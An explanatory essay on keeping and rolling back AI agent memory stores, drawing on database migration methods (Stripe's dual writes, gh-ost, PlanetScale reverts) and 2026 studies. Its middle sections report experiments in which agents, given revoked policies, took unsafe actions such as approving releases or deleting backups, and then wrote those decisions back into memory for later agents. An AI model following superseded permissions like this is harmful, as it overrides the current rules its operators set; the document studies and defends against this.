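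Sorting the two best matches by date put the current entry first in 92.5% of cases, but the old entry usually stayed among the five results the model would see. Murshed compared two ways of managing the store that returned the same first result for every question. One removed the outdated entries, and the other left them further down the list. With no dates shown, the two language models answering from these results scored 29.5 and 65.6 points lower when the outdated entries were still there.

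Outdated entries are also hard to detect by their similarity to newer ones. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that an old fact and its replacement have more similar vectors than two duplicates do. This makes sense because the old and new facts may differ by a single word, while two people often phrase the same fact differently. A similarity threshold that catches duplicates therefore can't separate them from contradictions.

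Overwriting the old entry removes the problem, but it also removes an easy way to undo the change. It also requires software that recognises when two sentences concern the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a program that looked for the subject's full name gave the current answer for 97.2% of questions when every entry repeated the name. When later entries used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the share fell to 16.9%. A program that accepted partial matches reached 71.4%.

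### Five memory systems and their revoked entries

Many memory products mark an old entry as invalid instead of deleting it, a practice called soft revocation. The mark is meant to stop the entry from doing harm. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether it has any effect in five systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

The researchers wrote nine scenarios, each with an old policy that allows a harmful action and a current policy that forbids it. One old policy lets a single reviewer approve a software release, and another lets staff send personal information to outside vendors. The researchers put both policies in the store, asked an ordinary question about the subject and gave the results to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent saw the text of the policies but not their dates or status. Each system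 was tested with nine models, with ten trials for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 810 trials per condition.

The old policy entered the store in one of two ways. In direct insertion, the researchers wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the format allowed it. In indirect insertion, they supplied plain text saying that the policy had changed, and the system had to work out the revocation itself. The systems failed in three ways:

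- **No mark.** After indirect insertion, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies in all nine scenarios and never marked the old one.
- **A mark that applications can't see.** Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios, but left the mark out of its search results. An application that uses Zep therefore can't filter by it.
- **A visible mark that the search ignores.** Graphiti returned revoked policies by default. mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off the filter that it normally applies.

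The paper's summary that no system enforces revocation by default needs qualifying. After direct insertion, mem0's normal filter withheld the old policy every time, and cognee and langmem had deleted it. Graphiti's failure is better established because Murshed independently found that its default search ignores its own marks.

Where the revoked policy was retrieved, it ranked above the current one in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0's filter off. The researchers' wording may partly explain the ranking, since the old policies tended to be more absolute than the new ones and may have matched the questions better.

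More capable models were not reliably safer. Rates of unsafe action ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both of which are small, cheap models. The rates varied more between scenarios. Agents acted unsafely in 81.0% of trials in the four scenarios without a safety rule in the prompt, and in 12.9% in the five where the prompt explicitly forbade the action. Most of the unsafe trials in the second group came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups cover different actions, so the gap doesn't measure how much a rule helps.

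Shen and colleagues then tried several defences on the two configurations that returned revoked policies, with 1,620 trials for each:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Hide records marked as revoked | 0% |
| Hide them and also instruct the model | 0% |
| Guard that hides marked or contradicted records | 0% |

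The instruction did little because nothing in the retrieved text showed which of the two policies was superseded. The check on the action did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policy, which it would not have in a real deployment. Hiding the records worked completely. In mem0, with identical data, that one setting determined whether agents ever acted unsafely in 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model.

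A filter needs a mark to act on, but the guard can also work without one by finding two contradictory search results and withholding the older one. After indirect insertion, this check removed the few unsafe actions that the filter had missed in mem0. With Zep it only lowered unsafe actions from 364 to 315 out of 810, and with cognee and Graphiti there were slightly more unsafe actions than with no defence. It also sometimes withheld current policies. An early version judged which record was older by the order of the search results, and in one setting it hid the current policy and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

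The filter puts old entries in a state that F1 doesn't need, in which programs keep the data but leave it out of ordinary searches. Marking the shop's 200 entries about the 60-day refund window as revoked protects customers only if every search excludes revoked entries. A filter on version tags could also hide entries in an old memory format, provided every search applied it.

### When agents write down what they concluded

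The filter's perfect score comes from agents that read the store once and wrote nothing. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues let agents record their decisions in 1,620 runs using Graphiti. In 714 of those runs, the first agent followed the revoked policy, and its decision went back into the store. Other agents then handled three related tasks in succession, either with the ordinary search or with the filter on.

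In about half of the runs, the researchers saved the decision directly as a new record, as an application that logs its agents' decisions might. In the rest, they passed it through Graphiti's usual process for taking in text, which selects what to keep.

| How the decision was saved | Search | Unsafe at task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct record | Ordinary | 98.0% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
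| Direct record | Filtered | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Usual process | Ordinary | 81.8% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| Usual process | Filtered | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

The filter still hid the revoked policy, but the agent's decision was a new record that nobody had revoked. Graphiti's usual process limited the damage by discarding most of the decisions. It stored 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded, which left 22 active. In 19 of these 22 runs, the next agent acted unsafely even with the filter on.

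These percentages cover only runs in which the first agent had already acted unsafely, so they overrepresent the scenarios and models most prone to unsafe actions. The 98.0% is therefore not comparable with the 44.2% from the main experiment. The comparison with the filter's earlier result is fairer, because that result was zero across all scenarios and models.

A second agent isn't an independent check if it reads the same store. When one agent had acted unsafely, a reviewing agent with its own question chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of cases. It still did so in 81.7% of cases without the first agent's written decision in the store. No agent acted unsafely when the filter was on for all of them.

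Version tags can miss part of the damage in a rollback. Suppose the stable version reads an entry the canary version wrote about the 60-day window, tells a customer she has until 12 March to return her boots, and saves a note of the promise. The note carries the stable version's tag, so a filter that hides everything from the canary version leaves it in place, and the next conversation starts from the wrong date. To find such notes, the team needs a record of which entries the agent had read when it wrote each note.

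### When old entries make memory worse than none

An agent with outdated memory can do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 random sequences of 160 tasks, each divided into four phases of 40. The right tool for a task stayed the same in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, reversed completely in the third, and changed back in the fourth. The software received no signal when a phase began.

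Their method, TEPA, files each entry under a key, such as the type of task, and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts it. With *s* supporting and *f* contradicting observations, the estimated chance that the entry is still valid is

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA revokes the entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with 10 supporting observations would survive 24 contradictions, so a second rule uses only recent results and reacts sooner. A revoked entry moves to an archive that the agent's searches exclude, but it could return from there.

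| Method | Tasks solved during the full reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep every entry active | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

A version of the test that used real files gave nearly the same figures. Zhou and colleagues explain why an agent can do worse with memory than without it. Let *ξ* be the probability that a search brings up an outdated entry, *η* the probability that the agent follows it, and *b* the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does net harm when *ξη* > *b*. If 40% of questions about returns bring up an outdated refund window and the agent follows it half the time, memory has to improve more than 20% of the answers to do net good.

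In these tests, a fixed program rather than a language model chose the tools, so they isolate the effect of the memory but don't show how often a real agent would follow an outdated note. The tests were also set up so that the keys were correct. When 20% of the keys were wrong, TEPA's score during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. In a further test on changing user preferences, keeping every entry again scored far lower than using no memory during the reversal, at 13.8% against 83.7%. A stricter version of TEPA avoided that drop, but over the whole test it scored no better than using no memory.

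Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA with a language model on an existing benchmark of updated facts. TEPA and simply overwriting the old value each answered 89.0% of the simple questions correctly, compared with 58.3% when every entry stayed active. On a much longer history, TEPA scored 0% and keeping every entry active scored 35.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of selecting from a long history, but both methods used the same search, so that difficulty alone doesn't explain why TEPA did worse.

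## Writing to two stores and comparing them

An agent that searches a single store can retrieve an old entry alongside its replacement. A team can avoid this by keeping the old and new forms in separate stores and letting each version of the program search only one. The team then has to write every change to both stores for as long as it may want to return to the old version.

### How Stripe moved its subscriptions

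*Online migrations at scale* (Xu, 2017) describes such a move at Stripe, which processes online payments. Stripe had stored subscriptions inside its customer records and wanted a separate table for them, so that one customer could have several subscriptions. It had to move hundreds of millions of them while keeping its service running.

| Step | The program writes to | The program reads from |
|---|---|---|
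| 1. Start dual writes | Old table, then new | Old |
| 2. Backfill older records | Old table, then new | Old |
| 3. Compare reads | Old table, then new | Both, but uses the old result |
| 4. Move reads | Old table, then new | New |
| 5. Move writes | New table, then old | New |
| 6. Remove the old data | New table | New |

Dual writes cover only changes made after they begin (Microsoft, 2026), so step 2 has to copy everything older. According to *4-Phase Migrations (Dual Writing)*, a set of notes on Xu's post, Stripe did this from saved snapshots instead of the live database and spread the work over many machines. In *How Stripe Achieves Zero-Downtime, Consistent Data Migrations at Scale*, Bhayani (2026) calculates that processing 100 million records one after another, at one second each, would take about three years.

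A backfill may copy data that is already out of date, so *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days* recommends skipping any record that the dual writes have already put in the new table. It also recommends leaving a marker in place of each deleted record. Without the marker, the backfill finds nothing in the new table and copies the deleted record back in.

For step 3, Stripe used Scientist, a GitHub code library, to run each read against both tables. Engineers got an alert whenever the results differed, and Stripe moved the reads only once the results matched.

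The old table stays usable for a rollback as long as it receives every write. *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (2015), an engineer's account of an earlier migration, describes a switch that controlled which table the program read. While both tables received every write, an engineer could flip the switch back immediately without losing data. This was no longer possible once the team stopped writing to the old columns and removed them.

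In the 2017 migration, Stripe kept rollback possible for longer by copying changes back to the old table in step 5. If it had stopped copying on Monday, a rollback on Wednesday would have reactivated the subscription of a customer who cancelled on Tuesday.

If the old table allows only one subscription per customer, the team can't sell anyone a second until it gives up the option of rolling back. Dual writes also don't protect against a program that computes the wrong value. If new code records a monthly plan as a yearly one, it writes the error to both tables, and the comparison finds no difference.

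### How the two copies drift apart

Kleppmann (2015), in *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure*, argues against dual writes altogether because of two faults. One arises when two requests change the same record at nearly the same time. Suppose request A sets a customer's plan to Basic and request B sets it to Premium:

| Moment | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A writes Basic | |
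| 2 | B writes Premium | |
| 3 | | B writes Premium |
| 4 | | A writes Basic |
| Result | **Premium** | **Basic** |

All four writes succeed, so nobody sees an error. The tables hold different plans until someone changes the plan again, and Kleppmann warns that a team may not notice for months.

The other fault is a crash between the two writes:

| Moment | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program writes Cancelled | |
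| 2 | Program crashes | |
| Result | **Cancelled** | **Active** |

If both tables are in one database, a transaction can ensure that either both changes are made or neither is. Many databases can't share a transaction with a separate database. Comparing reads from both stores helps, but it finds a mismatch only if someone reads the affected record while the comparison is running.

Agent memory has the same weakness wherever the text and its search index are stored separately. ChronoMem, for example, updates its index after committing a change to the memory, so the two can differ.

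### One log, or an outbox

Kleppmann's remedy is to write each change once, to a numbered log that programs can only add to. Every store reads the log in order and applies the changes. If the log holds Basic as entry 51 and Premium as entry 52, both tables end up with Premium. After a crash, a store resumes from the last entry it processed. The drawback is a short delay, during which a customer who has just changed her plan may still see the old one.

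An outbox lets the program keep writing to an ordinary database. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* describes it for sending messages between services, and it works the same way for keeping a second store up to date:

1. In a single transaction, the program changes the subscription and adds a row describing the change to an outbox table in the same database.
2. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox and sends each change to the second store.
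3. The relay deletes the row once the change has arrived.

A crash during step 1 leaves neither the change nor the outbox row. A crash between steps 2 and 3 makes the relay send the same change twice, so the second store has to recognise duplicates.

The order can still go wrong if the relay checks the table every few seconds. Decodable's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* explains that two simultaneous transactions may take numbers 51 and 52, and that 52 may finish first. A carelessly written relay then sends 52, records that it has handled everything up to 52, and never sends 51. Decodable recommends reading the database's log instead, which lists changes in the order they were committed.

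With either remedy, the old store may be slightly behind when the team decides to roll back, so the operator has to let it catch up before moving reads back to it.

Kleppmann points out that one can also replay the log from the beginning to build an experimental store, and throw that store away if it turns out badly, without affecting the existing stores. This comes close to what a team needs for agents.

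### A memory for each agent version

For an agent, the log is the record of its conversations, including what users wrote, what it replied and which tools it called. Two agent versions can read the same record and keep separate memory stores. Each version has to write its own conclusions to its own store, because if the canary version wrote to both, its wrong inferences would end up in both.

In the shop with the 30-day refund window, the stable version's store would contain none of the canary version's 200 inferences about a 60-day window. After a rollback, the stable version would read notes it had written itself, in its own format. It might still have a note that the canary version promised a customer 60 days. That note correctly records what the customer was told, but the stable version must not treat it as the shop's policy.

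After the team promotes the canary version, the stable version has to keep writing its memory, just as Stripe kept copying changes back. If it stops for ten days, it has 100,000 conversations to catch up on. A database can replay a log with little computation, but a language model has to read every conversation. Tests of a portable memory system, *MIGRO* (2026), give a sense of how much computation this takes. Giving each new model an existing memory saved it the 740 passes it would have needed to build one.

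### Comparing memories that share no sentence

Stripe's engineers could treat any difference between the two tables as an error. Comparing the text of agent memories this way would raise an alert for almost every entry, because two good memories of the same conversation may have no sentence in common. One version might save "wears size 39, needs a wide fit" and the other "exchanged the narrow boots for the wide ones, same size". *Rosetta Memory* (2026) gives a real example in which several models wrote quite different intermediate memories of the same material.

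One alternative is to ask a judge, usually another language model. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) starts from constructed user histories, so the researchers know which facts the memory should contain. For each fact, they check three things:

- whether a judge finds the fact in the store
- whether a question about it brings up the right entry among the first five results
- whether the agent then answers correctly

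This shows where the fault is, since a fact can be in the store and still never reach the agent. But a real shop has no list of everything its agent should remember. The test also checks only for missing facts, so a store with every expected fact and 200 false ones could pass.

*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) judges entries by what happens after an agent receives them. The judge can search and read the evidence from the run but can't change it. It decides whether the entry was relevant and accurate, whether the agent acted on it, and whether that helped or did harm. An entry that both helps and harms counts as harmful. This approach could catch an entry that gives the wrong refund window if a customer asks about refunds during the test.

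The other alternative is to compare how well an agent does later tasks. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, measured this for single entries. The model that wrote an entry did so without seeing the later question. In the main tests, the same model then acted as the reader and answered the question twice, with the same unrelated material in its prompt and with or without the entry. The usefulness of memory *m* for task *t* is the difference in score:

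Δ*U*(*m*, *t*) = score on *t* with *m* − score on *t* without *m*

One study tested 60 records of web page visits in 1,157 pairings with questions. Adding a record raised accuracy by 33 percentage points more when it contained the answer to the question than when it was added to a similar question it didn't answer (95% interval 21 to 46). Summaries helped less than the raw text.

The results for individual entries were much less reliable. Moving an entry to another place in the prompt changed whether it counted as helpful, neutral or harmful in 10% of cases. Even when Yang and colleagues paired entries with random questions, adding an entry made 14.5% of previously correct answers wrong. A team comparing two stores should therefore look at totals over many questions.

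The comparison also has to use tasks that depend on memory. Yang and colleagues found no measurable effect even from raw entries on two coding benchmarks. Two very different stores would tie on such tasks, so the result couldn't be used to judge either one.

A team comparing stores also has to keep the reader the same, because if each agent version reads its own store, the higher score may come from a better reader. *ContextFact* (2026) measured the effects of writer and reader separately by combining five models as writers with the same five as readers, on questions about long conversations. Changing the reader moved accuracy by 6.8 to 8.1 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.9 for changing the writer.

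The small effect of the writer differs from what Goyal and Ray found with free notes, where accuracy changed by roughly 10 points or more. ContextFact used stronger models and a different memory format, and either could explain the gap. Goyal and Ray also offer a measure that suits rollbacks. It compares how well reader *B* does with *A*'s store and with its own, after subtracting what *B* would score by guessing:

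retained performance = (*B* with *A*'s store − chance) / (*B* with *B*'s store − chance)

Suppose the stable version answers 80% of questions correctly with its own store and 68% with the canary version's, and guessing would get 20%. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores gives a ratio of 48/60, or 0.8, so the stable version would lose a fifth of its above-chance performance if it had to use the canary version's store.

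A value above 1 is possible. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a small model gained 1.36 and 1.33 points on two benchmarks when it used other models' memories.

A test that compares two stores must not change either one. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), each model could search the other's store but not write to it, so all four attempts at each task started from the same memory. The researchers also looked separately at tasks that a model had never solved without memory but that the model that wrote the store had solved, because a borrowed memory should help most there. There were 49 such tasks for one model but only 7 for the other, and a team with so few will have difficulty telling two stores apart.

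### Memories of replies the user never saw

A team can run a new agent version in shadow before users see any of its output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines this as running the new agent in parallel with the current one and showing users only the current one's output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests it for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, with staff at first recording the output without acting on it.

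The method resembles Stripe's comparison of reads, but a conversation depends on what each side has said. Suppose a customer writes that her boots are too tight. The stable version offers a refund, while the new version, in shadow, offers a larger size. The customer sees only the refund offer and replies "Yes, please". If the new version takes this as an answer to its own offer, it saves a false entry, "customer wants a larger size", even though its reasoning was sensible.

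The team can prevent this by discarding the shadow replies and having the new version write its memory from the actual conversation. The entries then describe real events, and the team can keep them if it promotes the new version. But this tests the new version only on conversations that the stable version led. For example, if the new version would have asked for the customer's shoe size and the stable version didn't, the answer isn't in the record.

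OpenAI's researchers similarly use real conversations to predict how a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a past conversation up to some user message and have the new model write only the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

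The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming every rate would stay the same, and it underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Early trials with several turns brought no meaningful improvement, but memory faults take longer to appear, and testing a single new reply can't show what happens when an agent reads its own mistaken note a week later.

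Simulated customers can react to the new version's own replies. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested this at the digital bank Nubank, using language models to play customers with questions about their cards. For each of four agent versions already in use, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated highly with those in real conversations, although four versions are few for a correlation. They then screened 29 configurations of a later agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live test, the configuration they chose raised the share of sessions resolved without a request for human support by 8.82 percentage points.

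A simulated customer can drift away from how a real one would behave, because each of its replies builds on its earlier ones. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) checks for this in recorded coding sessions by having the simulator write three replies in a row and comparing them with the real user's. Also, everything an agent saves to memory from simulated customers concerns people who don't exist, so the team can study the resulting store but has to delete it before release.

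### The cost of a second agent

In a database, a dual write adds one more write, but a second agent has to read the conversation, reason and often call tools. *Agent Rollout Strategies in 2026*, a guide from Future AGI, which sells tools for such tests, estimates that shadowing every request roughly doubles spending and recommends doing it for 24 to 72 hours. In the shop, three days would mean 30,000 extra conversations.

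Future AGI suggests a sample of 5 to 10% as a cheaper option. For memory, the team should sample customers instead of conversations. If it picks 5% of conversations at random, the new version has a 0.05⁴ chance, or 1 in 160,000, of seeing all four of a returning customer's conversations. The gaps would make its memory look poor. Shadowing everything that 5% of customers write costs about the same and keeps each history complete.

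The second agent also must not use real tools. Reading a table twice does no harm, but two agents handling the same return could pay the refund twice. Williams and colleagues add that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. At Nubank, the simulation software intercepted every tool call and returned invented results, which had to stay consistent throughout the conversation.

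Simulating tool results convincingly takes some work. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the first model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean that the second model couldn't tell the sessions apart.

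However, realistic results make false memories more likely. If an imitation tool confirms an $80 refund, the agent may save "refund of $80 issued", and nothing in the note shows that the payment never happened. The new version should therefore save lasting memories only from tool calls that the stable version actually made.

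## Building a copy out of sight and switching to it

With dual writes, the program has to keep two stores up to date. Online schema change tools do that work instead. The program keeps using the original table while the tool builds a replacement, called a shadow table, and then swaps it in. This avoids changing a large table directly, which could block the program's queries until the change finished.

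### How gh-ost builds the new table

GitHub's *gh-ost* does this for MySQL, a widely used database. Suppose the shop wants to change the structure of its orders table:

1. gh-ost creates an empty "ghost" table with the same structure as orders.
2. It makes the change to the ghost table, which is quick because the table has no rows.
3. It copies the existing orders into the ghost table in small batches.
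4. Meanwhile, it reads the binary log, MySQL's record of committed changes, and repeats on the ghost table whatever the program has changed in orders.
5. Once the two tables match, it swaps their names.

Without step 4, an order that a customer cancelled after gh-ost had copied it would become active again after the swap.

Older tools catch such changes with triggers, small routines that MySQL runs as part of each write. Triggers slow down the program, and an operator can't pause them without losing changes. GitHub's 2016 announcement of *gh-ost* describes triggers making a table or even a whole database inaccessible. Because gh-ost reads changes from the log after they are made, it can stop when the database is busy and catch up later. An operator can also postpone the swap until the next morning while gh-ost keeps the ghost table current overnight.

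GitHub continuously tests gh-ost on spare copies of its production databases. For each table, gh-ost runs a migration that makes no real change, then stops with both the original table and the new copy in place. The engineers then compare checksums of all the data in the two tables, which should match. They had run thousands of successful migrations this way before they first used gh-ost on a live database.

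### Swapping the names

The cutover is the moment when readers and writers switch to the new table. According to Vitess (2022), the project behind another such tool, the two tables must be completely in sync throughout the switch. The tool therefore has to pause writes briefly.

MySQL makes the switch awkward because a connection can't swap tables it has locked. As GitHub's *Cut-over step* explains, Facebook's tool renamed the old table and then the new one. Any query that arrived between the two renames failed because the table didn't exist.

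gh-ost avoids the gap by using two connections, a method set out in *Solving the non-atomic table swap, Take III* (2016):

1. Connection A creates a placeholder table named orders_old and locks both it and orders. New queries on orders have to wait.
2. gh-ost applies the last changes from the log to the ghost table.
3. Connection B asks MySQL to rename orders to orders_old and the ghost table to orders, in a single command. This command also has to wait, but MySQL puts it ahead of the waiting queries.
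4. Connection A checks that the rename is waiting, deletes the placeholder and releases the lock.
5. MySQL carries out the rename, and the waiting queries run on the new table.

The placeholder is there in case connection A fails early. The connection's lock would disappear, but the placeholder would still occupy the name orders_old, so the rename would fail and the program would keep using the original table. gh-ost could then try again.

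### Keeping the old table current after the swap

After the cutover, the old table still exists under its new name, but it lacks everything written since, so swapping the names back would lose those writes. In *Behind the scenes*, Guevara and Noach describe how PlanetScale solves this by continuing replication in the opposite direction. Vitess, the database software that PlanetScale uses, records its exact position in the log at the cutover. From then on, it also applies each new write to the old table, which is now the shadow of the new one. To revert the change, PlanetScale performs the same kind of cutover again.

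In their example, a migration drops the title column from a table of users, and the application stops working. After the revert, the earlier users have their titles back, and the table also includes Savannah, who joined after the first swap. Her title is blank because the column didn't exist when she signed up.

PlanetScale advertises its revert as a way to undo a change without losing data, but new writes survive only if the old table can hold them. PlanetScale's *Deploy requests* lists the exceptions. Like a down migration, the revert discards whatever users have written in a column that the migration added. It may also fail if the migration widened a text column from 10 characters to 50 and someone has since stored a 30-character value. Unlike a down migration, it restores the data that the migration removed.

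The option to revert also expires:

| Tool | When the old table receives new writes | How long a revert is possible |
|---|---|---|
| PlanetScale | Continuously after the swap | 30 minutes |
| Vitess | When an operator requests the revert | 24 hours |
| gh-ost (experimental) | When an operator requests the revert | While the old table and the necessary logs exist |

The Vitess limit comes from Vitess' *Revertible migrations*, which adds that an operator can revert only the latest successful migration on each table. gh-ost added a revert feature in 2026, according to GitHub's *Releases*. GitHub's *Reverting Migrations* explains that reverting works only if the operator set gh-ost to record its position in the log during the original migration.

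Half an hour is enough to notice that an application crashes without a column, but it would be far too short to notice the problem with the shop's canary version, which ran for four days and wrote wrong notes that caused no errors.

### Dreams, a shadow copy for agent memory

Anthropic's *Dreams* offers a similar procedure for agent memory, currently as a research preview. It is meant for memory stores that gradually fill with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries because agents save notes one at a time. A Dreams job takes an existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It clones the store, and a language model then reorganises the contents by merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it finds in the transcripts.

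The job usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. It never changes the input store, so the team can review the output before using it and delete it if the result is poor. If the job fails or someone cancels it, the team can still inspect the partial output.

| Step | Database tools | Dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Make a copy | Create an empty table in the new form | Clone the input store |
| Fill or convert it | Copy rows by a fixed rule | Have a model reorganise the entries and add new ones |
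| Include writes made meanwhile | Replay the log | **None documented** |
| Switch | Swap the names in one command | Attach the output store to new sessions |
| Keep the old copy current | Apply new writes to it (PlanetScale) | **None documented** |

The two gaps are an inference from the documentation, which describes a clone made near the start of the job and two separate stores at the end, but no step that would carry later writes from one to the other. Anthropic could add such steps, or the service could already do something undocumented.

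The conversion is also less predictable than in a database. GitHub can test gh-ost with a migration that should leave every row identical, but a Dreams job is supposed to change the text, so a checksum can't show whether it worked. Keeping the latest value is a poor rule after a faulty release. In the shop, an older note might give the correct 30-day refund window and a newer one the canary version's 60 days. A job run after the trial could then replace the 30 days with 60.

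The team could give the job instructions, but Anthropic intends these for general guidance, such as which subjects to focus on. An instruction to change a specific sentence usually has no effect, so the team would have to correct the entry directly in the output store.

### A timeline of lost entries

Suppose the shop keeps a separate memory store for each customer, and a Dreams job on one of them runs from 9:00 to 11:00. The team switches to the output at 11:00, finds a fault in it and goes back to the original at 13:00. If nothing copies writes between the stores, they develop like this:

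| Time | Event | Original store | Output store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Job clones the store | Shoe size | Shoe size |
| 10:00 | Customer gives a new address | Shoe size, address | Shoe size |
| 11:00 | New sessions start using the output | Shoe size, address | Shoe size |
| 12:00 | Customer asks for weekend delivery | Shoe size, address | Shoe size, weekend delivery |
| 13:00 | Team returns to the original | **Shoe size, address** | **Shoe size, weekend delivery** |

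From 11:00 to 13:00, the agent doesn't have the customer's new address. After 13:00 it has the address again but has lost the request for weekend delivery. In a database, replaying the log would have added the address to the new copy before the switch, and PlanetScale's reverse replication would have added the delivery request to the old copy.

Keeping a separate store for each customer at least makes such losses rare, since few customers will write during the two hours the job spends on their store. With a single store for all customers, a two-hour job would miss about 2,500 entries, since the shop's agent writes 30,000 a day, or 1,250 an hour if they are spread evenly.

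A team could try to replay the missing writes itself, using the version history that Anthropic keeps for each store. New notes are easy to add to the other store, but edits are harder because the model may have merged the edited note into a different document, leaving no obvious place to apply the edit.

Another option is to stop writing to the store before copying it. Anthropic lets a session read one store without changing it and save new entries to a second one. The team could set up new sessions this way, wait for older ones to finish and then start the job. Whether the team later used the job's output or went back to the original store, it would also attach the second store, so the agent would have both the address and the delivery request. This arrangement is inferred from the separate features. If the customer's old address is in the first store and the new one is in the second, the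 agent can read both.

Anthropic also allows attaching the output store alongside the original. This has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the agent can again read every outdated entry that the job removed.

### A new embedding model needs a second index

Shadow copies suit agent memory better when the text stays the same and only the search index changes. The vectors in that index come from an embedding model. Each model arranges texts in its own way, so software can't meaningfully compare vectors from different models. After a change of model, every entry needs a new vector.

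*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for replacing a search index, called a blue–green rebuild. The old index keeps answering searches while the team computes the new vectors and builds a second index from them. The team then checks the new index, moves searches to it and retires the old one. With hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of computing on specialised chips.

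Replacing the vectors inside a single index would avoid a second copy, but for a while that index would hold a mix of old and new vectors. Goyal and Ray tested such a mix by upgrading an embedding model from version 1.0 to 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepted both without reporting an error.

| Vectors in the index | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
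| All old | 42.6% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% |
| All new | 54.5% |

The half-converted index gave about 42% of the full gain over the old index, a modest shortfall for being halfway through. But the two models were versions of the same product, and a team that stopped there would get no warning that it was missing the rest of the improvement. Goyal and Ray recommend building a separate index and switching only when it is complete.

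Searches can do worse when the two models are less closely related. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) used a new model's vectors to search an index built with an old one. On three collections of text, these searches found 59% to 72% of what a fully rebuilt index would have found. Vejendla then added an adapter, a small learned conversion that turns each new query vector into an approximation of the old model's. After training on 20,000 texts that both models had encoded, adapters raised the share to between 95% and 99%.

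An adapter is attractive because the old index can stay as it is. Vejendla estimates that an adapter saves more than 99% of the computing needed to rebuild the index. That estimate is based on about 100 hours of GPU time to rebuild an index of a million texts, but another table in the same paper lists 0.5 to 1 hour for encoding a million texts, so the saving may be much smaller.

Zhao and colleagues object that these results judge adapters by the wrong standard. The old model still works with the old index, so an adapter is worth using only if it finds more than the old model does. In one of their tests, the old model put 83.4% of the relevant passages among its first ten results, and the new model put 88.1% there. An adapter therefore had to keep 94.7% of the new model's performance to match the old one. The best of five kinds of adapter kept 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat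 the old model for only one pair, by less than half a percentage point.

The researchers had more success with a method that uses the old index to pick 50 candidates for each search. The new model encodes any candidates that don't yet have a new vector, then ranks all 50. For the same pair of models, this came within about 0.2 percentage points of the new model's performance after encoding 26.4% of the collection. Searches took longer, since encoding 50 documents added 31 to 187 milliseconds. The rest of the collection still needed new vectors before the old index could be removed, so the method spreads out the encoding work without reducing it.

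This method also makes rollback harder because, as Zhao and colleagues set it up, documents written during the change get a new vector but no old one. If a team went back to the old model, its agent couldn't find those documents until the team encoded them with that model. A team can prevent this by encoding each new document with both models until it retires the old index, which is a simple form of PlanetScale's reverse replication.

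For agent memory, the extra encoding costs little. Goyal and Ray re-encoded stored conversations for about 1.3 cents per history, compared with a median of about 76 cents when a language model successfully rebuilt the notes. Re-encoding is also easy to repeat because an embedding model gives practically the same vector each time for the same text. The system can encode a late entry and add it to either index without having to place it among reorganised notes.

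### Sessions that are open during the switch

A database query that arrives during gh-ost's cutover waits briefly and then runs on the new table. An agent's session can last for days, and nobody can delay it in the same way. In Anthropic's product, a memory store can be attached only when a session starts, so a running session can't switch to another.

In the timeline above, a session that began at 10:30 would therefore keep using the original store after the switch at 11:00. If it saved a note at 11:30, that note would reach other sessions using the original, but not those that started with the output. Until all sessions using the original end, the shop has two active memories for the same customer.

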